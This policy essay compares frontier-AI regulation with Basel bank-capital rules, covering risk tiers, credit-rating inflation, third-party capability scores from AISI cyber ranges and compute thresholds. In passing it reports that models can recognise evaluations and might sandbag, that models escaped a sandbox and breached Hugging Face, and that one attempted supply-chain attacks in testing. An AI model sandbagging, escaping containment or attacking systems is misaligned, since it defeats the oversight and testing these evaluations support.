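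This is a serious problem for assignment by finding, because a model stays in the lower tier until a test shows that it belongs in the higher one. Under a presumption, a model is placed in the higher tier without a test but needs one to leave. If the tests are poor, harmless models stay there too long, or the regulator relies on bad evidence and moves a dangerous one to the lower tier. The regulator can limit the second mistake by making its decisions expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. Similarly, a model could return to its presumptive tier when its developer gives it new tools or trains it further.

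A stronger objection is that shared tiers could preserve early mistakes. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, did not require them, and made it a signal for further testing instead. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy, every developer might still be bound by the mistake. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is another reason not to put the current wording into a statute.

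But a developer that can revise its own tiers can also move a threshold it is approaching. Anthropic's July revision made clear that a steady or slowing overall pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic gave a plausible reason, that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. But the revision also narrowed the threshold four months before Anthropic announced that it had met it. A legislature could guard against both problems by defining the dangerous abilities in the statute and letting a regulator revise the triggers, tests and safeguards in public.

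## External credit ratings and third-party capability scores

A regulator that moves models between tiers based on evidence needs some of that evidence to come from outside the developer. Bank regulators already had outside judgments from credit rating agencies, whose grades run from AAA (extremely strong) to D (in default). Basel II incorporated those grades into its standardized approach in 2004.

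### From a grade to a risk weight

Basel I had given nearly every company loan the same 100% weight. BIS's *The First Pillar*, the part of Basel II that sets minimum capital, varied the weight with the borrower's rating:

| Rating of the company | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA– | 20% | 1.6 million |
| A+ to A– | 50% | 4 million |
| BBB+ to BB– | 100% | 8 million |
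| Below BB– | 150% | 12 million |
| No rating | 100% | 8 million |

A bank must hold 12 million of capital against a loan to a shaky company rated B, but only 8 million if the same company has no rating, so both do better if the company never seeks one. Supervisors were supposed to raise the risk weight for unrated companies where their country's default record justified it. A punitive weight for every unrated company would have hurt many sound small firms, because most companies outside the United States had no rating.

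A bank had to choose its agencies for each type of loan and use them consistently, so that it couldn't pick the most favorable rating for each loan. If two of its agencies disagreed, it used the higher risk weight. With three or more, it used the higher of the two lowest weights. For example, if one agency rates a company A and another rates it BB, the weight is 100%. A third rating of A lowers the weight to 50%, while a third rating of B leaves it at 100%. Because a third rating could lower the weight but never raise it, banks had a reason to add a lenient third agency.

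National supervisors decided which rating agencies to recognize, using six criteria: objectivity, independence, transparency, disclosure, resources and credibility. They also set the risk weight for each agency's grades. To guide this, an annex from BIS suggested benchmarks for the share of borrowers in each grade that default within three years. The long-run benchmark was 1% for BBB and 7.5% for BB. If an agency's BBB borrowers kept defaulting far more often than the benchmark, the supervisor could assign a higher risk weight to that agency's BBB grade.

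### What happened when rules relied on ratings

Legal recognition makes a good rating valuable even if the rating contains no new information. In February 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) certified a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, for use in bond investment rules. DBRS had already been publishing ratings, so certification changed only their legal status. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that bond yields then moved in the direction the DBRS ratings implied. A DBRS rating one notch higher cut a firm's cost of debt by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million. The effect came mainly from firms DBRS had rated more favorably than the other agencies had.

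*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how regulation that relies on ratings affects their quality. In the model, an agency can spend money to find out which borrowers are sound. If investors care only about information, the agency has to do this research, because nobody will pay for an uninformative grade. A rule that favors highly rated bonds gives borrowers another reason to buy a high grade. A small regulatory advantage can make ratings either more or less informative, but once the advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by giving up the research and selling high grades to everyone. Basel II's advantage was large, since a rise from BBB to AAA cut the capital a bank had to hold against a loan of 100 million by 6.4 million.

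The worst failures involved collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many debts and sell claims on them in layers. Losses hit the bottom layer first, and the top layer usually got an AAA rating. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and compared the AAA layer that a leading agency's own model supported with the one the agency approved. The agency often approved a larger layer, and the features of the deals do not explain the difference well. It added the most to CDOs for which its model supported the smallest AAA layers. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser standard, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA layer had only the level of protection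 expected of a BBB layer.

Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, which lets them shop around. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model a borrower that sees a proposed rating before it pays and buys only the ratings it likes. A second agency gives the borrower more to choose from, so competition can leave investors worse informed. Agencies are also more tempted to inflate ratings when many investors take them at face value. A regulation that converts ratings into risk weights has the same effect as adding many trusting investors.

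Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested the effect of competition on the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. Fitch, the third-largest agency, issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. The paper measured Fitch's share using about 1.1 million bond ratings from 1995 to 2006. Where that share was higher, the larger agencies, Moody's and S&P, gave higher ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine after controlling for each firm's finances and fixed traits.

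The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one specification, firms rated below BBB– were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated BBB– or better when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Accounting ratios predicted defaults as well in industries where Fitch had grown as they did elsewhere, which suggests that defaults in those industries were not harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause is that competition reduces future profits, which gives agencies less reason to protect their reputations. Agencies also get slow feedback, since they first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the bonds mature.

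Later work disputes part of this, so the case against competition itself is unsettled. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS did, and that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

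The evidence of ratings shopping is stronger for CDOs than for corporate bonds because the seller of a CDO could escape an unwelcome rating by withholding the data. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all public US corporate bonds, whether or not the company pays, because they can work from published accounts. Shopping is easiest where the rated party controls the information, as an AI developer does before it releases a model.

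### Removing ratings or keeping them

After the financial crisis, Congress required every federal agency to replace references to credit ratings in its rules with its own standard of creditworthiness, under Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The bank regulators' 2013 rules gave all company loans the same 100% risk weight, however risky the borrower. The rules used OECD country risk scores for loans to governments and a formula for securities such as CDOs.

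State insurance regulators had already replaced ratings of mortgage securities with a third party's estimates of expected losses, as Hanley and Nikolova (2020) describe in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*. The regulators chose the modelling firm themselves, starting with the asset manager PIMCO in 2009, so sellers of the securities could not shop around for a favourable estimate.

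The Basel Committee kept ratings for countries that allow them and divided the risk weights more finely. Loans to companies rated BBB now get a 75% risk weight instead of 100%. As with loans to other banks, a bank's own due diligence can only raise the weight. In countries that prohibit the use of ratings, the weight is 65% if the bank judges the company to be "investment grade" and the company has securities listed on an exchange. For most other companies, it is 100%. This restores some distinction between borrowers, but it relies on the judgment of the bank that benefits from the lower weight.

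### Candidates for an AI rating

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from the results of many models on many benchmarks, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one that is two units better scores 88%. At five units better, the score is 99.3%, and further progress hardly shows.

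An index like this measures general progress well but danger only loosely. A model's score could rise because it got better at mathematics, while its knowledge of virology stayed the same. The index would work better as a replacement for training compute when first sorting models than as a reason to apply a particular safeguard.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, reported horizons at 80% reliability that were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%. A law would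 have to specify the rate, and a model that builds powerful hacking tools would be dangerous whether it succeeded 50% or 80% of the time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has applied the same idea to hacking. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 8 months, and three months later it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises expected growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Newer models have since exceeded those projections too.

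### The December cyber test and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. These come closer to rating a specific danger than any general index does. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model averaged 16.

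AISI then built a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Its median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the five hours in Constantin's headline, and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

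The models had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the fictional company's research division. AISI gave them only this goal and had not deliberately built in a way to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

This bears directly on OpenAI's definition, under which a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second. AISI concludes that both models could break into a better-defended network with no human help, which is close to what that test describes.

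Zorz lists the caveats in AISI's technical report about how well the target was defended. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one of Windows's stronger security features for technical reasons. An error in the router's setup let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. The result is strong evidence of original attack research but weaker evidence that either model could defeat a company whose security staff were watching.

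Evidence on the first part of the definition is mixed. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite on FrontierCyber, a private evaluator's test on real software and hardware. The mixed evidence does not undermine the Critical rating, because the definition requires only one of its two parts.

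The FrontierCyber results expose a problem with using such difficulty labels in law. The model did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 17% on Hard and 15% on Medium. The small gap for Sol may be noise, but a regulator who required different safeguards for models that can solve Medium challenges and models that can solve Hard ones would want the Hard challenges to be reliably harder.

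AISI published its score after OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it, so the score could at most support a decision already made. An agency's credit rating, by contrast, determines the risk weight from the start.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Outside testers of unreleased models mostly work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

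The arrangements of late 2026 give evaluators more freedom than CDO sellers gave their rating agencies. Anthropic said in its October update on independent evaluators that it cannot veto reports by the METR staff who have employee-like access, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

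Redaction can still hide most of the reasoning. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusion but could not check much of the basis for it. Both companies also chose their own evaluators.

California has begun to regulate AI evaluators through two recently signed laws, which the Governor says state agencies must now put into effect quickly. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Together, the laws resemble the process by which a bank supervisor recognizes a rating agency, but the Governor does not describe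 either law as including a table that ties particular safeguards to particular results.

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 differ from capability scores because an auditor can establish that a company followed its procedures without grading how dangerous its models are. If developers hire and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that weakened credit ratings.

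Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Several of these researchers work for evaluators that would gain business from mandatory audits, but most of the proposals would restrict those evaluators.

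Having companies pay for ratings but not choose the rater would address the conflict of interest more directly. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate structured products, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. An AI regulator could collect fees from all large developers and assign evaluators itself, but so few are qualified that it might have only two or three to choose from for any one danger.

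### The recognition criteria applied to capability scores

**Objectivity** is the hardest criterion for a capability score to meet. Basel II required rating agencies to use a rigorous, systematic method validated against historical experience, with at least one year of backtesting and preferably three. The Epoch index and METR's horizons are systematic, and researchers can check whether they predict results on new tasks, but nobody can yet check whether they predict catastrophes.

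Capability scores are harder to check against outcomes than credit ratings, partly because there are fewer models than borrowers and catastrophes are rarer than defaults. Among 1,000 borrowers rated BBB, the Basel benchmark implies about 10 defaults in three years, so 30 would reveal a bad rating method. Suppose that developers release 50 frontier models a year, all with a score that implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the score is right, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If the true risk is three times as high, the chance is still about 22%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the score was right, and a regulator could not wait for a catastrophe to learn that it was wrong.

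Regulators can partly get around this problem for cyberattacks, because smaller incidents are common enough to count. They could check whether models with high scores on cyber ranges are used more often in real break-ins. There is no comparable record of smaller incidents for biological weapons.

Even a year of validation may be too long. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer". By the time AISI announced the results, eight months after a model first completed The Last Ones, two models had beaten it. Unlike a credit rating agency, which can use the same AAA-to-D scale for a century, an evaluator has to keep building harder tests and show how the new scores relate to the old ones. Epoch's method helps relate them, provided that some models take both tests and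 neither test is at its ceiling.

Unlike a bond, a model can also react to being evaluated. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that can recognize a test could deliberately underperform on it, or "sandbag", although recognizing a test does not mean the model will do so.

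**Independence** varies more between evaluators than between types of score. Epoch built FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with funding from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. AISI is publicly funded and does not need developers' fees. But Basel's criterion also covers political pressure, and in 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and narrowed its focus. AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A developer that refused to allow this could leave AISI with only the protected public version.

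Basel II's transparency criterion asked that each rating be available to domestic and foreign institutions on equal terms and that the general method be public. Epoch and METR largely meet this standard, and AISI published a technical report on Zero Energy. Publishing all the test tasks would be a mistake, because developers could train on them. CDO sellers similarly used an agency's published model to design deals that just qualified for AAA. The sensible compromise is to publish the method and enough sample tasks for critics to judge the test, and to keep the rest secret.

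The **disclosure** criterion goes further, requiring the meaning of each grade, the period it covers, the actual default rate in each grade, and how often ratings change grade. Capability evaluators can define their scores well, and AISI said openly what its range left out, but evaluators have no harm rates to disclose. They could publish something like the movement between grades by retesting older models with newer tools. AISI notes that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide might each improve on its results, so a score from the week of release is probably a lower bound on what the model will eventually do.

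Capability evaluators are closer to meeting the standard on **resources**. In its first two years or so, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems across several fields. Computing is a minor expense. At the median price, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would cost about $2,000. The scarce resource is people who can design a realistic network, or a safe stand-in for a biological weapon, faster than models outgrow it, so coverage is thin. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover three OpenAI models, and it expects to test other developers' models later, so its range cannot yet serve as a common standard for all firms.

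**Credibility**, in Basel's sense, comes partly from being relied on by independent parties. AISI does well on this criterion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, responded to the results by urging organizations to reassess their defenses.

No current capability score meets all six criteria, and more funding and better governance will help least with objectivity. A lower score therefore shouldn't automatically bring lighter safeguards, the way a better credit rating brings a lower risk weight, but scores could still be useful in other ways.

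### How a rule could use a score

Regulators could use third-party scores more safely by following Basel III's one-way due-diligence rule. A high score from a recognized evaluator could move a model to a stricter tier at once, while a low score would count only as evidence for the regulator to examine. Developers would then gain little from finding a lenient evaluator, because a low score would bring no automatic benefit. This would remove most of the regulatory advantage that drives rating inflation in the model of Opp, Opp and Harris.

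The rule for conflicting scores should also differ from Basel II's, which could discard the harshest of three ratings. A model has a capability if one competent evaluator has demonstrated it, even if two others failed to find it. The strictest well-founded result should therefore decide the tier.

An untested model should start in a tier at least as strict as the one a bad result would bring, unlike under Basel II, which treated unrated companies more leniently than those with the worst ratings. For models whose weights are public, a regulator can commission tests without the developer's consent, much as Moody's and S&P rate some bonds that nobody paid them to rate. These tests matter because AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, although that finding predates the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

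Developers already advertise high scores on coding and science, which gives a regulator some leverage. Basel II required a bank to use the same ratings for its capital calculation and its own risk management. A regulator could similarly require a developer to report the same results it gives to customers and investors, so that it couldn't market a model as excellent at security research while telling the regulator that the model is weak at it.

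Strict use of high scores has a drawback, because tests can overestimate capabilities as well as miss them. The router error in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If a similar error decided a model's tier, the developer should have a quick way to get the test repeated on a corrected network, with the stricter safeguards in place until the new result arrived.

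## Where to set the line and how to revise it

Regulators have to choose the compute threshold that sets a model's starting tier, usually before the model exists, though a good test can later move the model to a different tier. Calibration means choosing that threshold and deciding how to revise it. Any threshold will impose unnecessary duties on some harmless models above it and fail to impose necessary ones on some dangerous models below it. Raising the threshold spares more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones.

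The total cost of a line at *T* FLOP is

$$\text{cost}(T) = S \times h(T) + H \times d(T),$$

where *h*(*T*) is the number of harmless models above the line and *d*(*T*) the number of dangerous ones below it. As before, *S* is the cost of needless safeguards on one model and *H* the net loss from leaving one dangerous model without them. Lowering the line pays as long as the share of dangerous models among the newly covered ones exceeds *S*/(*S* + *H*). Only the models near the line matter for this. The danger of the very largest models is a reason to have a line somewhere, but no reason to put it at 10^25 instead of 10^26.

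*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast for the end of 2026 of 77 released models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26, so lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would add 53 models. Suppose that one of the 53 is dangerous and that the duties cost $5 million per model. Covering the 52 harmless models would then cost $260 million. If the duties were certain to prevent a $1 billion disaster, the lower line would be clearly better. If they had only a one-in-four chance of preventing it, the expected saving would be $250 million, and the higher line would be slightly better.

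Because these inputs are made up, the formula is most useful for working backward from a proposed threshold to the assumptions that would justify it. Someone who prefers 10^26 to a lower threshold must believe that nearly all the models between the two are harmless, that the duties are expensive, or that the duties would prevent little harm.

American legislators have seldom argued in these terms. President Biden's 2023 order inspired their high thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 came out of bargaining. A State Assembly committee analysis lists its increase from $100 million to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

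### How Basel chose its numbers

The Basel Committee also relied on judgment, not a theory of bank failure, when it set the 8% minimum capital ratio in 1988. For Basel II it had much more evidence, including decades of default records from rating agencies and banks. It built the formula for internal models around the explicit standard that a bank's capital should cover its credit losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

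The Committee then tested drafts through quantitative impact studies, in which banks calculated the capital they would need under the proposed rules. It checked the results against its aim of keeping total required capital roughly where Basel I had left it. In a US study of 2004–05, required capital fell by 15.5% overall and by 26% at the median bank, which alarmed US regulators and helped delay the rules there. After a further international study, the Committee confirmed in 2006 that banks would multiply their modelled risk-weighted assets for credit by 1.06 to bring the total back up.

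The financial crisis showed that the target itself was too low. The Committee had used impact studies to compare the new total with the old one, but not to test whether the old one was enough. In 2009 the Committee raised the standard weight on AAA-rated securities made from other securitizations from 20% to 40%. Basel III later raised the minimum for common equity from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a 2.5% buffer. The standard weight on mortgages, by contrast, fell from 50% in Basel I to 35% in Basel II, before the latest rules tied it to the size of the loan relative to the value of the property.

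AI regulators could copy the impact studies fairly easily by asking each developer, in confidence, how much compute its models used and what a proposed set of duties would cost. The target is harder to copy, because safeguards have no common unit and a regulator therefore cannot aim to keep their total constant. It could instead set a target for its own workload, such as the number of models its staff can examine properly in a year. That is a sensible limit on what an agency takes on, but it depends on the agency's budget rather than on how dangerous the models are.

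AI also lacks loss data, because serious incidents are few and developers rarely disclose the training compute of the models involved. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face within hours. SB 53's definition of an incident excluded that breach, so the case doesn't support a lower compute threshold. If every incident report had to state the model's training compute, even as a range, regulators would slowly build a record like the data on borrower defaults behind Basel II.

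### How many models a fixed line covers

A regulator can at least forecast its caseload. Kumar and Manning estimated how many released models will pass a fixed line by the end of each year, with a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time:

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
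| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The method starts from the world's supply of AI computing. One projection showed it growing 3.4-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which yields growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of each year's total to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that between large and small models in line with past proportions, where typically about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Finally, they drew individual models at random until these had used up the allocated compute, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

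The ranges matter more than the medians. The results depend heavily on the size of each year's largest training run, and only about six past yearly values are available. The medians are probably too low because Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or expensive to train. Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023 and found every actual count inside the predicted range. But they had fitted the model to data from those same years, which made the check easier than predicting future counts.

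Epoch's April 2025 count allows a small test of the forecasts on newer data. Epoch counted 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, six of them from the previous two months, and two above 10^26. At three new models a month, the number above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by December, above the median forecast but well within the range. The forecast for 10^26 looks less reliable, since McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a leading developer mostly stayed below that threshold in 2026.

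The number of regulated models may differ from these figures. The EU's rules don't apply to a model that its developer offers only in China, for example, while a company that heavily modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own. The forecast also leaves out models that developers use only internally, which can also pose serious risks.

### Why a fixed line ages in both directions

As training runs grow, more models pass a fixed line, and many of them will be well behind the best. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so models that are as capable as those the line was meant for can slip below it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, what took 10^26 FLOP takes

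$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

two years later.

Threefold a year is close to the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, whose range would put the two-year figure between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. Newer research suggests that no single rate applies at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the past gain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. A line at 10^26 may therefore become outdated faster than one at 10^23. If AI is now doubling the pace of research, as METR thinks plausible at Anthropic, the threefold annual fall would become ninefold, and the two-year figure for 10^26 would be about 1.2 × 10^24.

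To keep the threshold at a fixed level of capability, a regulator has to cut it to a third of its value each year. To keep covering only the models nearest the frontier, it has to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, which they were doing by a factor of four to five a year when Kumar and Manning wrote. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be about 1.1 × 10^25 under the first policy and roughly 2 × 10^27 under the second, a difference of nearly 200 times. No single number can fix both missed models and needless burdens, because raising the threshold misses more models and lowering it adds more needless burdens.

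Whether the line should rise or fall over time depends on where the danger comes from. Help with making a known pathogen is about equally dangerous whether or not better models exist, so the line should fall. Abilities that nobody has seen before are a danger mostly in the newest models, so a line that rises with the frontier makes more sense for them. Defenses can also justify a higher line, because a generation of models is less of a threat once companies have patched the software flaws it can find.

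### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic (2026) proposed a much lower compute threshold than American laws use. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

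The proposal drew little attention until October 16, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks objected the next day that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", 24/7 Wall St. reported. In late November, he argued that a line at 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that smaller firms would struggle with costs that large laboratories can easily absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

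Sacks is right that a start-up could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $17 million at the price per operation of DeepSeek-V3's final run. But a start-up that spent that much would still be far from meeting either financial condition in the June framework. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the bill keeps the framework's conditions on scope, it would exempt nearly every start-up.

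The word "eventually" in Sacks's objection deserves more weight. The framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation, but AI revenue could grow much faster than prices, and more companies would then pass $500 million. Those that also train their own large models would be covered even if the models were unremarkable. Their reporting burden would be limited, because a developer would have to publish a full report on a newly released model only if it was materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. The annual review could also raise the financial thresholds.

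The distance from the frontier that Sacks cites is weaker evidence, because a model does not become safe when a rival trains one a hundred times larger. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, anyone who thought in October 2023 that 10^26 was the right line, based on what models could do, should find 10^25 too high now. The 10^27 figure is also hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure, which would put most of the 2026 Claude models less than a factor of ten above Anthropic's proposed line.

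The financial conditions that answer Sacks have a cost of their own, since they leave out a dangerous model from a small company.

Safety advocates criticized the draft bill for other reasons, which bear more on how the rules could be revised than on where the threshold is set. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also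 override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

That is odd in a proposal from a company that expects AI to advance very quickly, and it fits poorly with the June framework, which called for an agency to keep guidance current. Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the language on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". Hashim reports that Cimino suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

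### Ways to revise a line

**Expert review** can be quick. California's governor released a recent expert group's report about two months after ordering it. The group advised the state's Government Operations Agency, and its four outside members included Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and legal design, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. But experts can only advise, and legislators must act to change a threshold set in statute, which gives opponents another chance to bargain over it, as they did over SB 53's revenue figure.

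**Delegated acts**, the EU's method, let a regulator raise or lower the threshold, subject to a veto, and explain its reasons in public. The regulator can also put off an unpopular decision for years, and companies that face new duties will lobby it harder than members of the public who face a small and uncertain risk. Requiring it to publish the evidence each year, even when the threshold stays the same, would make such delay easier to see. The regulator must be able to both raise and lower the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act does not allow.

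**A line tied to the frontier** moves by formula. In the version that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator identifies the model with the most training compute at the start of each quarter, and during that quarter the rules cover any new model that uses at least a tenth as much. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the line for the quarter is 5 × 10^25. The median forecast is that this line would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. For fixed lines, the forecast for 2028 alone is about 48 new models above 10^25 and 34 above 10^26. The fixed lines' totals of 165 and 81 by the end of 2028 are cumulative, so they are less suitable for comparison with the annual figures.

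A steady caseload helps an agency that has to hire scarce experts. But under the formula, one developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the line tenfold for everyone, and a rival planning a 10^26 FLOP run would no longer have to meet the duties. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret, and a company planning a nine-month project can't tell where the line will be when it finishes.

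Basel uses a relative measure for a narrower purpose. Each year regulators score the world's largest banks by their shares of activities such as cross-border lending, and require those with high scores to hold extra capital. The risk weights on their loans don't depend on how the banks rank. AI rules could similarly use a relative line to select the models that government experts examine in person and an absolute line to trigger basic safeguards. A model that fell behind the frontier would then no longer be selected for close inspection but would keep its safeguards.

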